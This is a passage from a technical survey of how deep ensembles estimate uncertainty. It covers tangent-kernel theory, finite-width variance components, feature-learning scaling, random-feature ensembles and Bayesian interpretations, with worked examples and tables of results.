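| Handwritten digits | One network | 257 | 0.008 | 0.888 |
| Handwritten digits | Refitted linear copies | 106 | 0.003 | 0.930 |
| Handwritten digits | Deep ensemble | 2,845 | 0.011 | 0.932 |
| Clothing | One network | 158 | 0.006 | 0.840 |
| Clothing | Refitted linear copies | 89 | 0.005 | 0.904 |
| Clothing | Deep ensemble | 1,587 | 0.013 | 0.876 |

The times for the linear copies apparently leave out training the original network. If we add it, the method takes 363 seconds on the digits, about an eighth of the ensemble's time, and 247 seconds on clothing, less than a sixth.

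The proof doesn't cover these image experiments, because they use the cross-entropy loss, for which the linear model has no unique solution. With this loss, there is no simple rule for choosing γ. Wilson and colleagues suggest using the largest value for which the copies' training loss stays below the original network's. Performance also depends on the network. With a small fully connected network trained on digits, the variance separated clothing from digits with an AUROC of only 0.67.

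The copies all share the features of one trained network, so if that network has learned a feature that fails on new data, every copy has it. Separately trained members might not all learn that feature, so an ensemble could reveal an error that the linear copies can't.

Wilson and colleagues left He and colleagues' modified ensemble out of their main comparison. On a toy problem with targets from y = x³, its error bars were far too small, and Wilson and colleagues suspect that the infinite-width kernel is a poor approximation in practice. The scale of the targets is another possible cause. The curve reaches 64 at the edge of the training data, but the modified ensemble's error bars don't depend on the targets, so they would be too small unless someone rescaled the targets or the error bars.

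### A score without any further training

*TULiP* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives a score for cases where the user has a trained network but not its training data. The score is based on how much the final network's output at an input z would have changed if its function had been perturbed slightly at some time before training ended. An ensemble measures something similar, because its members differ by a perturbation at the start of training.

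Suppose the disturbance changes the function by at most a at any input, and the disturbed and undisturbed networks end within b of each other on the training data. Under training with a fixed kernel, the two networks' predictions at z differ by at most

C · minₓ ‖∇f(z) − ∇f(x)‖ + 2a + b

where the minimum is over the training inputs. If z and x have similar gradients, training moves the outputs at both by similar amounts, so agreement at x carries over to z. The score is therefore a distance to the nearest training input, measured between gradients instead of between pixels.

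We can check this against the exact variance in the running example. The squared gradient distance from x₁ is 2 + 2 − 2Θ(r), which is 0.80 at 30°, 2.12 at 60°, 3.36 at 90°, 4.12 at 120° and 4 at 180°. The ensemble variance ranks the five inputs in the same order, with 120° slightly above 180°. The two measures differ at 2x₁, the input in the same direction as x₁ but twice as long. Every ensemble member makes the same prediction there, so the variance is 0, but the squared gradient distance is 2, which is the more sensible warning.

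The constant C grows exponentially with the training time after the disturbance, so the bound is useless as an estimate of the actual change, but Zhang and colleagues use it to rank inputs. They also replace the minimum over training inputs with a looser bound that needs only the trained weights and a few calibrated constants.

Two quantities in the looser bound depend on z, and perturbing the weights gives both without computing gradients. Adding small random noise to all the weights changes the output at z by an amount whose average square is proportional to Θ̂(z,z). The second perturbation moves the weights slightly further in the direction that training moved them, and a larger change in the output at z lowers the score. Finding that direction requires the initial weights, which are usually unknown, so the method uses their average, which is 0 for most layers.

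The method then rescales the noisy predictions so that their spread matches the bound, averages their class probabilities and uses the entropy of the average as the score. With M noisy copies of the weights, it evaluates the network M + 2 times per input and needs no training. Zhang and colleagues tested it on OpenOOD, a large benchmark for detecting unfamiliar images, and report that it improved on earlier methods that work with an already trained network, most clearly for unfamiliar images that resemble the training data.

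## How do finite width and feature learning change an ensemble's spread?

The Gaussian process formula assumes that all ensemble members share one tangent kernel and that training doesn't change it. In networks of practical width, each member starts with its own random kernel, which changes as the network learns features. The random initial kernels add a label-dependent component to the ensemble variance. Feature learning can have a larger effect, because very wide networks that are scaled to learn features end up making the same predictions, even far from the data.

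### Four parts of the variance

A linearised network of finite width follows the familiar formula with its own initial kernel Θ̂ in place of Θ. With Q̂(x) = Θ̂(x,X) Θ̂(X,X)⁻¹, the trained function is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Q(x)(Y − f₀(X)) + [Q̂(x) − Q(x)](Y − f₀(X))

Without the last term, this is the formula for infinite width. The difference Q̂ − Q varies from member to member, and its typical size is of order 1/√n for n hidden units. Kobayashi and colleagues use this to split the ensemble variance into four parts:

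- The initial-function part is the variance of f₀(x) − Q(x) f₀(X), as at infinite width.
- The kernel part is the variance of Q̂(x)Y. It is all that remains if every member starts from the zero function.
- The interaction part is the variance of [Q̂(x) − Q(x)] f₀(X), which needs both a random kernel and a random initial function.
- The correlation part collects the covariances between these random terms.

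The kernel, interaction and correlation parts shrink as 1/n, and the remainder shrinks as 1/n². The exact variance may not exist at finite width, because rare initialisations make Θ̂(X,X) nearly singular. Kobayashi and colleagues avoid this problem by approximating Q̂ as a linear function of the kernel's deviation from its mean. Their proof covers one hidden layer, and their extension to deeper networks is informal.

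In the running example, at the test input 60° from x₁, the initial-function part is 0.648 at every width. For a target y, the kernel part is 0.438y²/n, the interaction part is 0.438/n and the correlation part is −1.42/n. The correlation part is negative because hidden weights that happen to make a network's initial outputs at x and x₁ unusually similar also make Θ̂(x,x₁) large, so training carries more of the correction from x₁ to x.

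| Hidden units | Variance at the test input, target 1 | Variance at the test input, target 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.643 | 1.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.648 | 0.691 |
| 10,000 | 0.648 | 0.652 |
| ∞ | 0.648 | 0.648 |

The infinite-width formula for the variance is accurate even at 100 units when the target is 1, a typical size for an untrained network's output. When the target is 10, the variance at 100 units is 66% larger than the formula predicts.

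The labels don't affect the variance at infinite width, but at finite width they affect the part that comes from random errors in the kernel. This part weights the errors by Θ(X,X)⁻¹Y, which grows with the size of the labels and also has large entries when similar inputs have different labels. For two training inputs 10° apart, the weights are 0.26 and 0.26 if both labels are 1, but 6.0 and −5.8 if one label is 1 and the other is 0. The kernel errors at neighbouring inputs are similar and partly cancel, but the members still tend to disagree more when the function is hard to fit. Finite ensembles are therefore somewhat sensitive to the labels, though less so as the networks get wider.

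### Do these parts survive ordinary training?

The split describes linearised networks, but ordinary training also changes the kernel. If the kernel's change altered the variance by much more than 1/n, we could learn nothing about real ensembles from the three small parts. The theorem of Lee and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it bounds the gap between a network and its linearised version only by a constant times 1/√n.

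Kobayashi and colleagues assume that the total change in the kernel during training shrinks as 1/n, which gives a tighter bound. Under this assumption, they prove that the gap in outputs also shrinks as 1/n and that, for one hidden layer, the resulting change in ensemble variance is at most of the same order as the variance of the random-kernel term. The proved rate for the kernel's change is only 1/√n, but their experiments and earlier ones found 1/n. The proof also requires an activation whose slope has no jumps, which excludes ReLU.

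Ordinary training may change the variance by up to about as much as the random kernels do, so there is little point in calculating the 1/n² terms. A stronger result holds for members that start from the zero function. Their outputs vary by only about 1/√n, so an error of order 1/n in the outputs changes their variance by at most about n^(−3/2), which is small compared with the variance from the random kernels.

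To check the bound, Kobayashi and colleagues trained fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers on 100 handwritten digits. They divided the difference in variance between linearised and ordinary ensembles by the sum of the kernel and interaction parts. This ratio stayed bounded as width increased, which matches the proof's prediction.

### Experiments that remove one source of noise

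Kobayashi and colleagues trained 300 linearised ReLU networks, each with 512 hidden units, on a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a star, and plotted the variance over the plane. The initial-function part of the variance varied with distance from the data, the kernel part with the angle to the data, and the interaction part with both.

They then trained ensembles of 100 linearised networks on 100 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. The kernel and interaction parts fell as 1/n and the remainder as 1/n², even in networks with four hidden layers, which the proof does not cover. These parts were still noticeable at fairly large widths, and their size depended heavily on the architecture and the data.

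The same paper shows how to remove each source of noise from ordinary networks. To remove the initial-function noise, one subtracts each member's initial function before and during training, so that only the random kernels differ. To remove the kernel noise, one starts all members from the same weights, subtracts their shared initial function and adds to each member the fixed output of a different untrained network. The following results are for ensembles trained by stochastic gradient descent on the full training sets, with AUROC as the measure of how well the variance detects unfamiliar images:

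| Sources of noise | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, LSUN scenes | MNIST accuracy | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both (ordinary ensemble) | 62.7% | 0.557 | 0.884 | 95.7% | 0.974 |
| Random kernels only | 57.0% | 0.554 | 0.791 | 94.4% | 0.924 |
| Random initial functions only | 58.8% | 0.455 | 0.864 | 97.5% | 0.988 |

On the digits, the ordinary ensemble's AUROC lies between those of the other two, and removing the kernel noise improves both accuracy and detection. On the photographs, the ordinary ensemble is the best. The networks are small, and an AUROC of 0.557 is close to guessing, so the table is better evidence that both sources of noise matter than it is for removing either.

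Kobayashi and colleagues suggest using quick linearised training on a subset of the data to predict how well a full ensemble will detect unfamiliar images. This worked only partly. For the scenes, the three ensembles ranked the same with 1,000 training images as with the full set. For the house numbers, the ensemble with only random kernels was the best with 1,000 images (0.562 against 0.516 for the ordinary ensemble), but it lost this advantage with the full set.

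Their largest test used WideResNet 28-10, a large convolutional network, with eight members per ensemble and batch normalisation. They acknowledge that the theory does not cover this network. Accuracy was about 90% with cross-entropy and 78% with squared error. They report that subtracting the initial function improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar images, but they counted an improvement when p < 0.2, a lenient threshold. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, subtraction made no real difference. With cross-entropy the score was 0.831, against 0.830 for the ordinary ensemble, and with squared error both scored 0.739. The choice of initial function still affects this network's uncertainty after training, but the effect is modest and varies between data sets.

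### Two ways to scale a wide network

In all of these calculations the network's features hardly move, because of the scaling of the weights. We can describe both standard scalings by adding one number, γ, to the running example:

f(x) = (√2/(γn)) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x), trained with learning rate γ²n

The learning rate cancels the factor 1/(γn) in the gradients, so at the start of training the same kernel Θ̂ determines how the output responds to errors for any γ. Setting γ = 1/√n gives the original running example. Holding γ fixed as n grows gives a different limit, often called mean-field scaling.

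In the fixed-kernel scaling, the effects of all n units add up, so each needs to change only by order 1/√n to fit the label. When each unit's contribution carries a factor 1/n instead of 1/√n, each has to change by an amount that doesn't shrink as n grows. A rough estimate from the initial kernel is that fitting the label 1 at x₁ with γ = 1 changes a typical active unit's weights by about 0.7 along x₁, compared with about 0.007 in the fixed-kernel scaling with 10,000 units.

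| Property | Fixed-kernel scaling, γ = 1/√n | Feature-learning scaling, γ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the initial output | Order 1 | Order 1/√n |
| Change in a typical hidden unit's weights | Order 1/√n | Order 1 |
| Tangent kernel during training | Stays fixed | Changes in response to the labels |
| Ensemble variance at the test input as n grows | Tends to 0.648 | Tends to 0 |

For deep networks, the equivalent of the last column is the maximal update parametrisation, which Greg Yang and Edward Hu developed. As He explains in his thesis, it makes the output layer's initial weights smaller by a further factor of 1/√n, so an infinitely wide network outputs exactly 0 at the start of training. It also adjusts each layer's learning rate so that the hidden layers receive larger updates. Networks can therefore learn features even at infinite width, although the limiting equations are much harder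 to solve than the kernel formula.

### What feature learning does to the variance

Under the feature-learning scaling, both sources of disagreement vanish as the network widens. The initial functions shrink to 0, and the kernels change during training in the same way in every member. An ensemble of infinitely wide networks therefore has variance 0 at every input, including those far from the data. *Deep Ensemble Uncertainty Fails as Network Width Increases* (2021), a workshop paper, is about this result.

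We can estimate the variance that remains at finite width in the running example, supposing first that the kernel doesn't change. The initial function is smaller by a factor of γ√n than in the fixed-kernel scaling, so it contributes a variance of 0.648/(γ²n). The random kernels still contribute 0.438/n for a target of 1. With γ = 1 the total is 1.09/n, and 40% of it comes from the random kernels, whose contribution was negligible before. The standard deviation at the test input is 0.10 with 100 units and 0.01 with 10,000, compared with 0.80 in the fixed-kernel scaling at either width.

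All these ensembles have seen the same single example, so the data don't justify an 80-fold difference. The size of the spread depends on the width and the scaling, so anyone who uses it as an error bar has to calibrate it. The pattern of the spread across inputs can still be informative. As n grows, n times the variance tends to a fixed function of the input, so the ranking of inputs by uncertainty can stabilise even as the variance shrinks to zero.

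*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) studies a similar loss of uncertainty in large models, called epistemic uncertainty collapse. Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, reflects how much the members of a deep ensemble disagree, so it is 0 when they all make the same prediction.

### How wide must networks be to agree?

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary networks come close to the feature-learning limit in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of many widths with the maximal update parametrisation and compared their outputs on individual test points as well as their average losses. In most experiments they used each training example only once or a few times.

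| Task | Training | Width at which networks roughly agree |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | One pass | 128 channels |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | Four passes | About 512 channels |
| Wikitext-103 (text) | One pass | About 4,000 units |

Practitioners use all of these widths. The language model GPT-3, for example, has a width of up to 12,288. Feature kernels and transformer attention patterns also converged as the networks widened. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency in networks with fixed-kernel scaling.

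The variance due to random initialisation was inversely proportional to width, as the theory predicts. For narrow networks, however, most of the difference from a wide network was a shared error that averaging over initialisations did not remove. A single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrower ones. Because an ensemble's spread doesn't measure errors that all its members share, the spread of a narrow ensemble misses most of the gap between its predictions and those of a wider network.

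The agreement also weakens with longer training. On ImageNet and the text data, narrower networks gradually fell behind wider ones. Late in training, the loss decreased with width as a power law, with an exponent that differed between tasks. A theory that keeps only the first correction in 1/n predicts an exponent of 1 for every task. When the networks trained for many passes on a fixed set of 200,000 images, their predictions on test images still converged with width. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were wrong, the variance was much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks did better than ensembles of wide ones. Wide feature-learning networks therefore agree most reliably when data are plentiful and clean.

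### How kernel fluctuations evolve

The estimate of 1.09/n does not include the change in the kernel during training. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculate its effect by tracking how the outputs and kernels fluctuate around their infinite-width values throughout training. These fluctuations are of order 1/√n, and the calculation allows any strength of feature learning γ. The equations apply at leading order in 1/n, and their derivation uses theoretical-physics methods and is not a rigorous mathematical proof.

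In the running example, if the kernel doesn't change, a member that starts from the zero function and has kernel value Θ̂ at x₁ has an error of e^(−Θ̂t) at time t when the label is 1. A small difference between Θ̂ and its average of 2 changes the error by −t e^(−2t) times that difference. Since Θ̂ has variance 12/n, the variance of the output at x₁ is 12t² e^(−4t)/n. It rises from 0 to a peak of 0.41/n at t = 0.5 and falls back to 0 as all members fit the label. At the test input, the variance ends at 0.438/n instead of 0.

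Feature learning reduces the final variance in networks with one hidden layer. The reason is easiest to see with linear units instead of ReLU. For one training example with target y, Bordelon and Pehlevan's equations imply that a network whose output starts at 0 and whose kernel value starts at Θ̂₀ ends with a kernel value of

√(Θ̂₀² + 4γ²y²)

With γ = 0 the kernel doesn't change during training. With γ = 1 and y = 1, members whose kernels start at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2 end at 2.69, 2.83 and 2.97, so the spread falls from 10% on either side of the middle value to 5%. It falls because a member with a smaller kernel takes longer to fit the label and learns more features in that time.

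Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the theory with 1,000 tanh networks of 256 hidden units, each trained on one example. The normalised inner product between the training and test inputs was 0.5, as in the running example. The measured variances closely matched the predictions, and stronger feature learning reduced the variance of both the prediction at the test input and the kernel.

The benefit is less clear in other settings. In deep linear networks, kernel fluctuations build up from layer to layer, and stronger feature learning can raise the peak variance during training even though it reduces the kernel's final variance relative to its mean. In a simple model with P training examples and n hidden units, the variance of the training outputs grows in proportion to P/n, so the leading-order theory breaks down when P is about as large as n.

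Bordelon and Pehlevan trained ensembles of six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and found that wider networks consistently had lower variance when compared at the same training accuracy. Without that adjustment, wider networks seemed to disagree more because they trained faster. At a width of 64, stronger feature learning also reduced the variance and hardly affected accuracy. This is evidence from a realistic task that the members' disagreement can change substantially while their accuracy does not.

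### Bayesian networks that choose their kernel

Conditioning the NNGP prior on data leaves its kernel fixed, so the posterior has no feature learning either. *Beyond NNGP* (Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito, 2026) recovers feature learning using large-deviation theory, which studies events whose probability shrinks exponentially as n grows. The result concerns Bayesian neural networks with random normal weights, not ensembles trained by gradient descent.

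In a wide random network, the kernel K̂ of the last hidden layer is almost always close to K. A different kernel κ has a probability of roughly e^(−n I(κ)), where the cost I(κ) is 0 at K. Papagiannouli and colleagues divide the network's outputs by √n and multiply the log-likelihood of the data by n, so that the evidence in the labels can compete with this cost. For squared error, the posterior then concentrates on the kernel that minimises

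I(κ) + ½ Yᵀ [κ(X,X) + I]⁻¹ Y

where the I inside the brackets is the identity matrix. The second term is smaller when the labels are plausible under κ. If the labels are not all 0, the best kernel always differs from K.

For the running example's ReLU units and a single training input, we can solve this numerically. The NNGP kernel has the value 1 at x₁, and the posterior changes it as follows:

| Rescaled target at x₁ | Kernel value the posterior selects | Prediction at x₁ | Prediction with the fixed NNGP kernel |
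|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 1.47 | 1.00 |

A large target therefore increases the kernel's scale, an adjustment that the infinite-width ensemble formula cannot make.

The effect depends on the rescaling. In a network with n hidden units, a rescaled target of 1 is a target of √n on the original scale, which is 100 prior standard deviations when n is 10,000. Under this rescaling, the posterior's spread relative to the targets shrinks as the network widens, much as the spread of a feature-learning ensemble does. If the targets and the likelihood keep their ordinary size as n grows, the kernel returns to K. Papagiannouli and colleagues report that the theory accurately describes networks of moderate width, including output distributions with heavier tails than a normal distribution, but their experiments use only one hidden layer.

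### Where a fixed kernel still predicts well

In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) measured how much data it takes before finite width matters. They trained ReLU networks to learn polynomials on a sphere, with 20 training sets and 20 initialisations for each setting. They subtracted each network's initial function, so all disagreement due to initialisation came from the random kernels. They varied the strength of feature learning by changing the output scale.

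With little data, networks that barely learned features had the same test error as the infinite-width kernel. With more data they did worse than the kernel, and an ensemble of 20 networks removed most of the difference. Initialisation accounted for half of a network's error when the number of examples P was roughly proportional to √n, where n is the width. This scaling depends on the task. Here the error of the infinite-width kernel fell as 1/P², while the variance due to random kernels was about 1/n, and the two are equal at P = √n. Ignoring constants, that is about 32 examples for 1,000 hidden units. On realistic tasks the error usually falls more slowly with data, so the fixed-kernel prediction should hold up to a larger P. If the error falls as 1/P, the transition comes at about P = n.

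The transition also affects how well disagreement indicates error. Below it, members share most of their error, so their disagreement is much smaller than their error. Above it, most of a single network's error is random and varies between members, so their disagreement reflects that error, although averaging their predictions already removes much of it.

Stronger feature learning delayed the transition and lowered the variance at every training-set size. At intermediate training-set sizes, feature-learning networks had lower error than the infinite-width kernel, which the fixed-kernel theory can't explain. He describes a similar gap on standard image tasks, where infinite-width kernels generally do worse than trained convolutional networks, and reports evidence that a network's tangent kernel gets better at classifying images during training.

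He also describes a theory by Allen-Zhu and Li in which feature learning itself makes ensemble members disagree. Suppose that either the headlights or the windows are enough to recognise a car in most training images. Some members may then learn only headlights and others only windows. On a side view that hides the headlights, the members would disagree, and averaging them would help. In this account, the initial weights affect which features a network learns. They cannot do so if every member has the same fixed kernel.

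Kernel regression can still match these networks' test error if it uses each network's tangent kernel from the end of training. Atanasov and colleagues fitted it to the same data and found a close match at widths of 177, 421 and 1,000, with both weak and strong feature learning. Averaging the members' final kernels before the regression gave a lower error than averaging their predictions, although the advantage was negligible when feature learning was strong.

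These results support the method of Wilson and colleagues, which samples functions around one trained network using its final kernel. The infinite-width formula needs only the architecture and the training inputs, but the final kernel of a feature-learning network also depends on the labels and the member's initial weights, so we have to train the network to find it.

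## Outside the infinite-width limit, what does an ensemble's disagreement measure?

In the infinite-width limit with a fixed kernel, all of an ensemble's disagreement comes from the members' random initial functions. Networks of practical width also learn features, and many start with outputs close to zero, so their disagreement needs a separate explanation. Researchers have described it as the effect of adding width, the spread of a Bayesian posterior, the part of statistical uncertainty that comes from training, or an artefact of the scale of the initial weights.

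### Disagreement as the effect of adding width

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) studies random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose hidden weights are random and frozen. Training changes only the output weights. Each model has more hidden units than there are training examples, so it can fit every label. The output weights start at zero, and gradient descent finds the smallest ones that fit the data. The differences between ensemble members therefore come only from their random hidden weights.

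In the running example, a model of this kind with n hidden units and target y at x₁ predicts

f(x) = y K̂(x,x₁) / K̂(x₁,x₁)

where K̂ is the random kernel of its hidden layer. As n grows, K̂ approaches K and the prediction at the test input 60° from x₁ approaches 0.609y, the mean of the NNGP posterior.

Dern and colleagues' main theorem is that the average prediction of infinitely many models of the same finite width equals the prediction of a single infinitely wide model. The variance across the finite-width models is therefore the expected squared change in one model's prediction if we gave it infinitely many hidden units, which is why the paper describes ensemble variance as a measure of the effect of more capacity.

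The equality is exact when the features are Gaussian, meaning that each hidden unit's outputs at different inputs are jointly Gaussian. In general it is only approximate, because the proof contains an error in the step that requires a sum of fractions to average to zero. The numerators average to zero and the denominators are all greater than 1, but this doesn't guarantee that division brings the sum closer to zero, as the proof assumes. The denominators differ, so division can shrink the positive terms more than the negative ones.

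The discrepancy is small. In the running example, infinitely many 100-unit models average about 0.613 at the test input for a target of 1, compared with 0.609 for the infinitely wide model. A single 100-unit model typically differs from the infinitely wide one by 0.105. The interpretation of the variance therefore holds to a good approximation. (The theorem's assumptions exclude ReLU itself but allow smooth approximations to it, for which these numbers are nearly the same.)

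Averaging models therefore helps about as much as widening one. At the test input, an ensemble of five 200-unit models and a single 1,000-unit model both have a variance of about 0.0011 around the infinite-width model's prediction. In experiments on Californian house prices, Dern and colleagues found that test error fell with the total number of parameters in the same way for ensembles and single models, both with random-feature models and with ordinary three-layer networks.

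In one exception, two large ensembles trained from different initial weights made much more similar errors than two large single networks did, although the theory predicts equal similarity. The paper suggests that large single networks may be less stable to train, but does not test this.

### When that variance matches a posterior

With Gaussian features, the variance across random-feature models has an exact formula. For N training examples, it is

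[k(x,x) − k(x,X) k(X,X)⁻¹ k(X,x)] × Yᵀ k(X,X)⁻¹ Y / (n − N − 1)

The bracket is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process with kernel k. The rest of the expression is the same for every input x, so the ensemble variance ranks inputs in the same order as the posterior variance. The scale of the ensemble variance depends on the labels and the width. In the running example, the variance at the test input would be 0.629y²/(n − 2), so a user could recover the posterior variance by rescaling.

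Real hidden units don't produce Gaussian outputs. A ReLU unit's output is never negative, and its values at a few inputs determine its weights and so its values everywhere else. With ReLU features in the running example, a target of 1 and large n, the variance behaves quite differently from the posterior's:

| Angle from x₁ | NNGP posterior variance | Variance across ReLU random-feature models, times n |
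|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.224 | 0.479 |
| 60° | 0.629 | 1.105 |
| 90° | 0.899 | 0.797 |
| 120° | 0.988 | 0.192 |
| 180° | 1 | 0 |

At the input opposite x₁, every ensemble member predicts 0, although the posterior there is as uncertain as the prior. No hidden unit is active at both inputs, so fitting x₁ leaves the output weights of the units active at the opposite input at zero. The infinitely wide model also predicts 0 there, so the ensemble's zero variance correctly measures the effect of adding width, but it badly understates the posterior uncertainty.

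Dern and colleagues observed similar mismatches in simulations with six training points and 200 ReLU features. They conclude that the variance has no general Bayesian or frequentist meaning, and they advise caution about using it in safety-critical settings or to choose which data to collect.

### What a zero start leaves out

These models all start from the zero function, so they lack the random initial function that dominates the infinite-width formula. If we train the same models from random output weights instead, they form a last-layer ensemble whose variance at the test input stays near 0.629 however wide the members are. The capacity account therefore describes the part of the variance that comes from random kernels, which Kobayashi and colleagues separated from the part due to initial functions.

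Disagreement more plausibly measures the effect of finite width in networks scaled to learn features, because there it vanishes as the width grows. Even in those networks, it doesn't capture the errors that members share, which were large in the narrow networks that Vyas and colleagues trained.

### Evidence from image classifiers

The idea that disagreement tracks capacity came from experiments. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of five networks, using ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They tested the ensembles on the original images and on shifted ones, such as corrupted images or images of the same classes from another source.

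Their analysis splits an ensemble's uncertainty exactly into two parts. Let U be 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities, which is 0 when all the probability is on one class. The U of the averaged prediction equals the members' average U plus the variance of their probabilities, summed over classes. If ensembles offer something that a single network cannot, this variance should be higher on shifted images than on familiar ones even when the members' average U is the same for both.

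The variance was higher on shifted images overall, but the difference almost disappeared when Abe and colleagues compared images with the same average U. The remaining difference was a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Shifted images produce more disagreement because they make each member less confident, and members disagree more when they are less confident.

This variance also measures how much the ensemble improves the prediction. The Brier score of a prediction is the squared distance between its class probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better. The members' average score exceeds the ensemble's score by exactly the variance. (The paper prints this difference with the wrong sign.) Suppose two networks are certain that an image shows a cat and two are certain that it doesn't. If it is a cat, the members score 0, 0, 2 and 2, an average of 1. The ensemble's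 prediction of 50% scores 0.5, and the variance is the remaining 0.5.

Abe and colleagues then compared this gain with the gain from a larger network. An ensemble of four 18-layer networks had almost the same Brier score as one 18-layer network four times as wide, and the two improved on a single small network on largely the same images. Ensembles and single networks also showed the same relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. They conclude that an ensemble is a practical way to improve predictions and uncertainty estimates, but that a larger network can replicate both improvements.

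These shifted images still belong to the training classes, so the comparison doesn't test objects the networks have never seen. Hofman and colleagues found that ensembles were clearly better than one network at detecting photographs from outside the training distribution, though a larger single network might do as well. Disagreement can also correlate with the benefit of added capacity and still track missing data, since a hard image with few similar training examples may benefit from both more capacity and more data.

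### The scale of the initial weights

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes a more sweeping objection, using linear regression. Suppose each member starts from random weights with standard deviation α and fits all the labels exactly. Training never changes the part of the weights that the training inputs don't constrain. Let Px be the part of a new input x that lies outside the span of the training inputs. The ensemble variance at x is then α²‖Px‖², while a Bayesian whose prior gives the weights standard deviation τ has posterior variance τ²‖Px‖².

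The ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². If an engineer sets α = 0.1 to keep training stable and the sensible prior has τ = 1, the variance is 100 times too small. The paper concludes that disagreement is initialisation noise carried through training.

When the data determine every weight, the error has a different form. Suppose ten labels, each with noise variance 0.25, measure the same unknown number. Every member of an ensemble estimating this number will end at the average of the labels, so the ensemble variance is 0. With a very broad prior, the posterior variance is 0.25/10 = 0.025.

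The objection about scale is right, but it is less damaging than the paper suggests. In the linear model with exact labels, the ensemble ranks all inputs by uncertainty in the same order as the posterior, so a single scale factor fitted on held-out data would correct its error bars. Training the ensemble in this case is the sample-then-optimise procedure with the wrong prior scale. In a real network the mismatch goes beyond scale, because the kernel of the initial functions and the kernel that governs training have different shapes.

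### Which solutions training reaches

Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, ask whether ensembles are Bayesian without relying on infinite width. They treat training as a search over distributions of weights instead of individual weight settings. For a distribution Q, they consider the objective

(average loss under Q) + λ D(Q, P)

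where P is a reference distribution, D measures how far Q is from it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and λ = 1, the best Q is the Bayesian posterior with prior P.

Gradient descent also works on probability distributions if we measure the distance between two of them by how far probability mass must move to turn one into the other. We can simulate it with a large set of weight settings, called particles, that move together. With λ = 0, the particles don't affect one another, and each follows the gradient of its own loss. Deep ensembles train this way, so an ensemble follows the same descent as a Bayesian method but without the prior.

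The paper's first theorem gives the distribution of each ensemble member's weights at the end of training. It assumes that the loss has countably many local minima and that technical conditions hold that make gradient flow converge. The probability that a member ends at minimum mᵢ is then the probability that its initial weights lie in the region from which gradient flow leads to mᵢ.

For example, suppose a loss depends on one weight and has two minima, at −1 and 2, with the boundary between their regions at 0.5. If the initial weight is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, 69% of members end at −1, even if the minimum at 2 is much deeper. A posterior would favour the deeper minimum and spread some probability around each one. Wild and colleagues therefore say that deep ensembles are not a Bayesian procedure in any usual sense.

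Wild and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of countably many minima fails for most modern networks. When a network has more weights than it needs, the weight settings that fit the data form continuous surfaces. They argue that the dependence on the initial distribution remains. This holds for the linearised network, where each member ends at the point on the surface nearest to its initial weights. But their conclusion then has an exception, because for a linear model with exact labels and initial weights drawn from the prior, those nearest points are exact posterior samples.

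We can also make the procedure Bayesian by adding the penalty back. Each training step then pulls every member towards the prior and adds random noise. Under certain conditions on the loss and prior, the distribution of each member's weights converges to the posterior. Wild and colleagues call this a deep Langevin ensemble, and they propose a version in which members also repel one another.

These corrections did not consistently help. Each of the three methods was best on some of the eight regression data sets. On a simulated robot arm, ordinary ensembles had a negative log-likelihood of 0.33 (lower is better) and Langevin ensembles 13.25. On wine quality, ordinary ensembles scored 14.65 and repulsive ensembles 7.13.

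Wild and colleagues attribute this to the small number of members. They ran 20 particles on a toy loss with 2,000 equally deep minima, and 16 of them each ended in a minimum that no other particle reached. The noise moved particles around within their minima but not between them, so all three methods found the same minima. A few trained networks can therefore perform much like a few approximate posterior samples, even if they come from different distributions.

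### A prior learned from the data

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*. Empirical Bayes takes the prior from the data instead of from earlier beliefs, commonly by choosing the prior that gives the observed data the highest average likelihood.

Their argument starts with the case where every weight setting the prior allows gives the data the same likelihood. By Bayes' rule, the posterior then equals the prior. If the prior can be any distribution, the one that makes the data most likely puts all its probability on weight settings with the maximum likelihood. These all have the same likelihood, so this prior is its own posterior.

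A deep ensemble whose members all reach the maximum likelihood is such a distribution, with probability 1/M on each member, so it is an exact posterior for a prior learned from the data. The proof assumes that some weight setting attains the maximum likelihood and gives the data positive probability, that the prior can be any distribution, and that the approximate posterior can match the exact one. With cross-entropy, separable classes and unbounded weights, no setting attains the maximum, but one does if training keeps the weights within bounds. Real training also stops before it reaches the maximum.

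The theorem is correct, but it gives little support to the ensemble's error bars. By the same argument, a single fully trained network is an exact posterior, with all its probability on one weight setting and no disagreement anywhere. The learned prior can be extreme. For example, if three coin tosses all come up heads, it puts all its probability on the coin always landing heads, so the posterior predicts heads on the next toss with probability 1.

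Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that these priors are arguably too strong, since they make Bayesian inference trivial. They also point out that infinitely many priors are equally good by this criterion, so it can't be used to choose the one with the best uncertainty. They suggest looking for priors that are more diverse or less concentrated.

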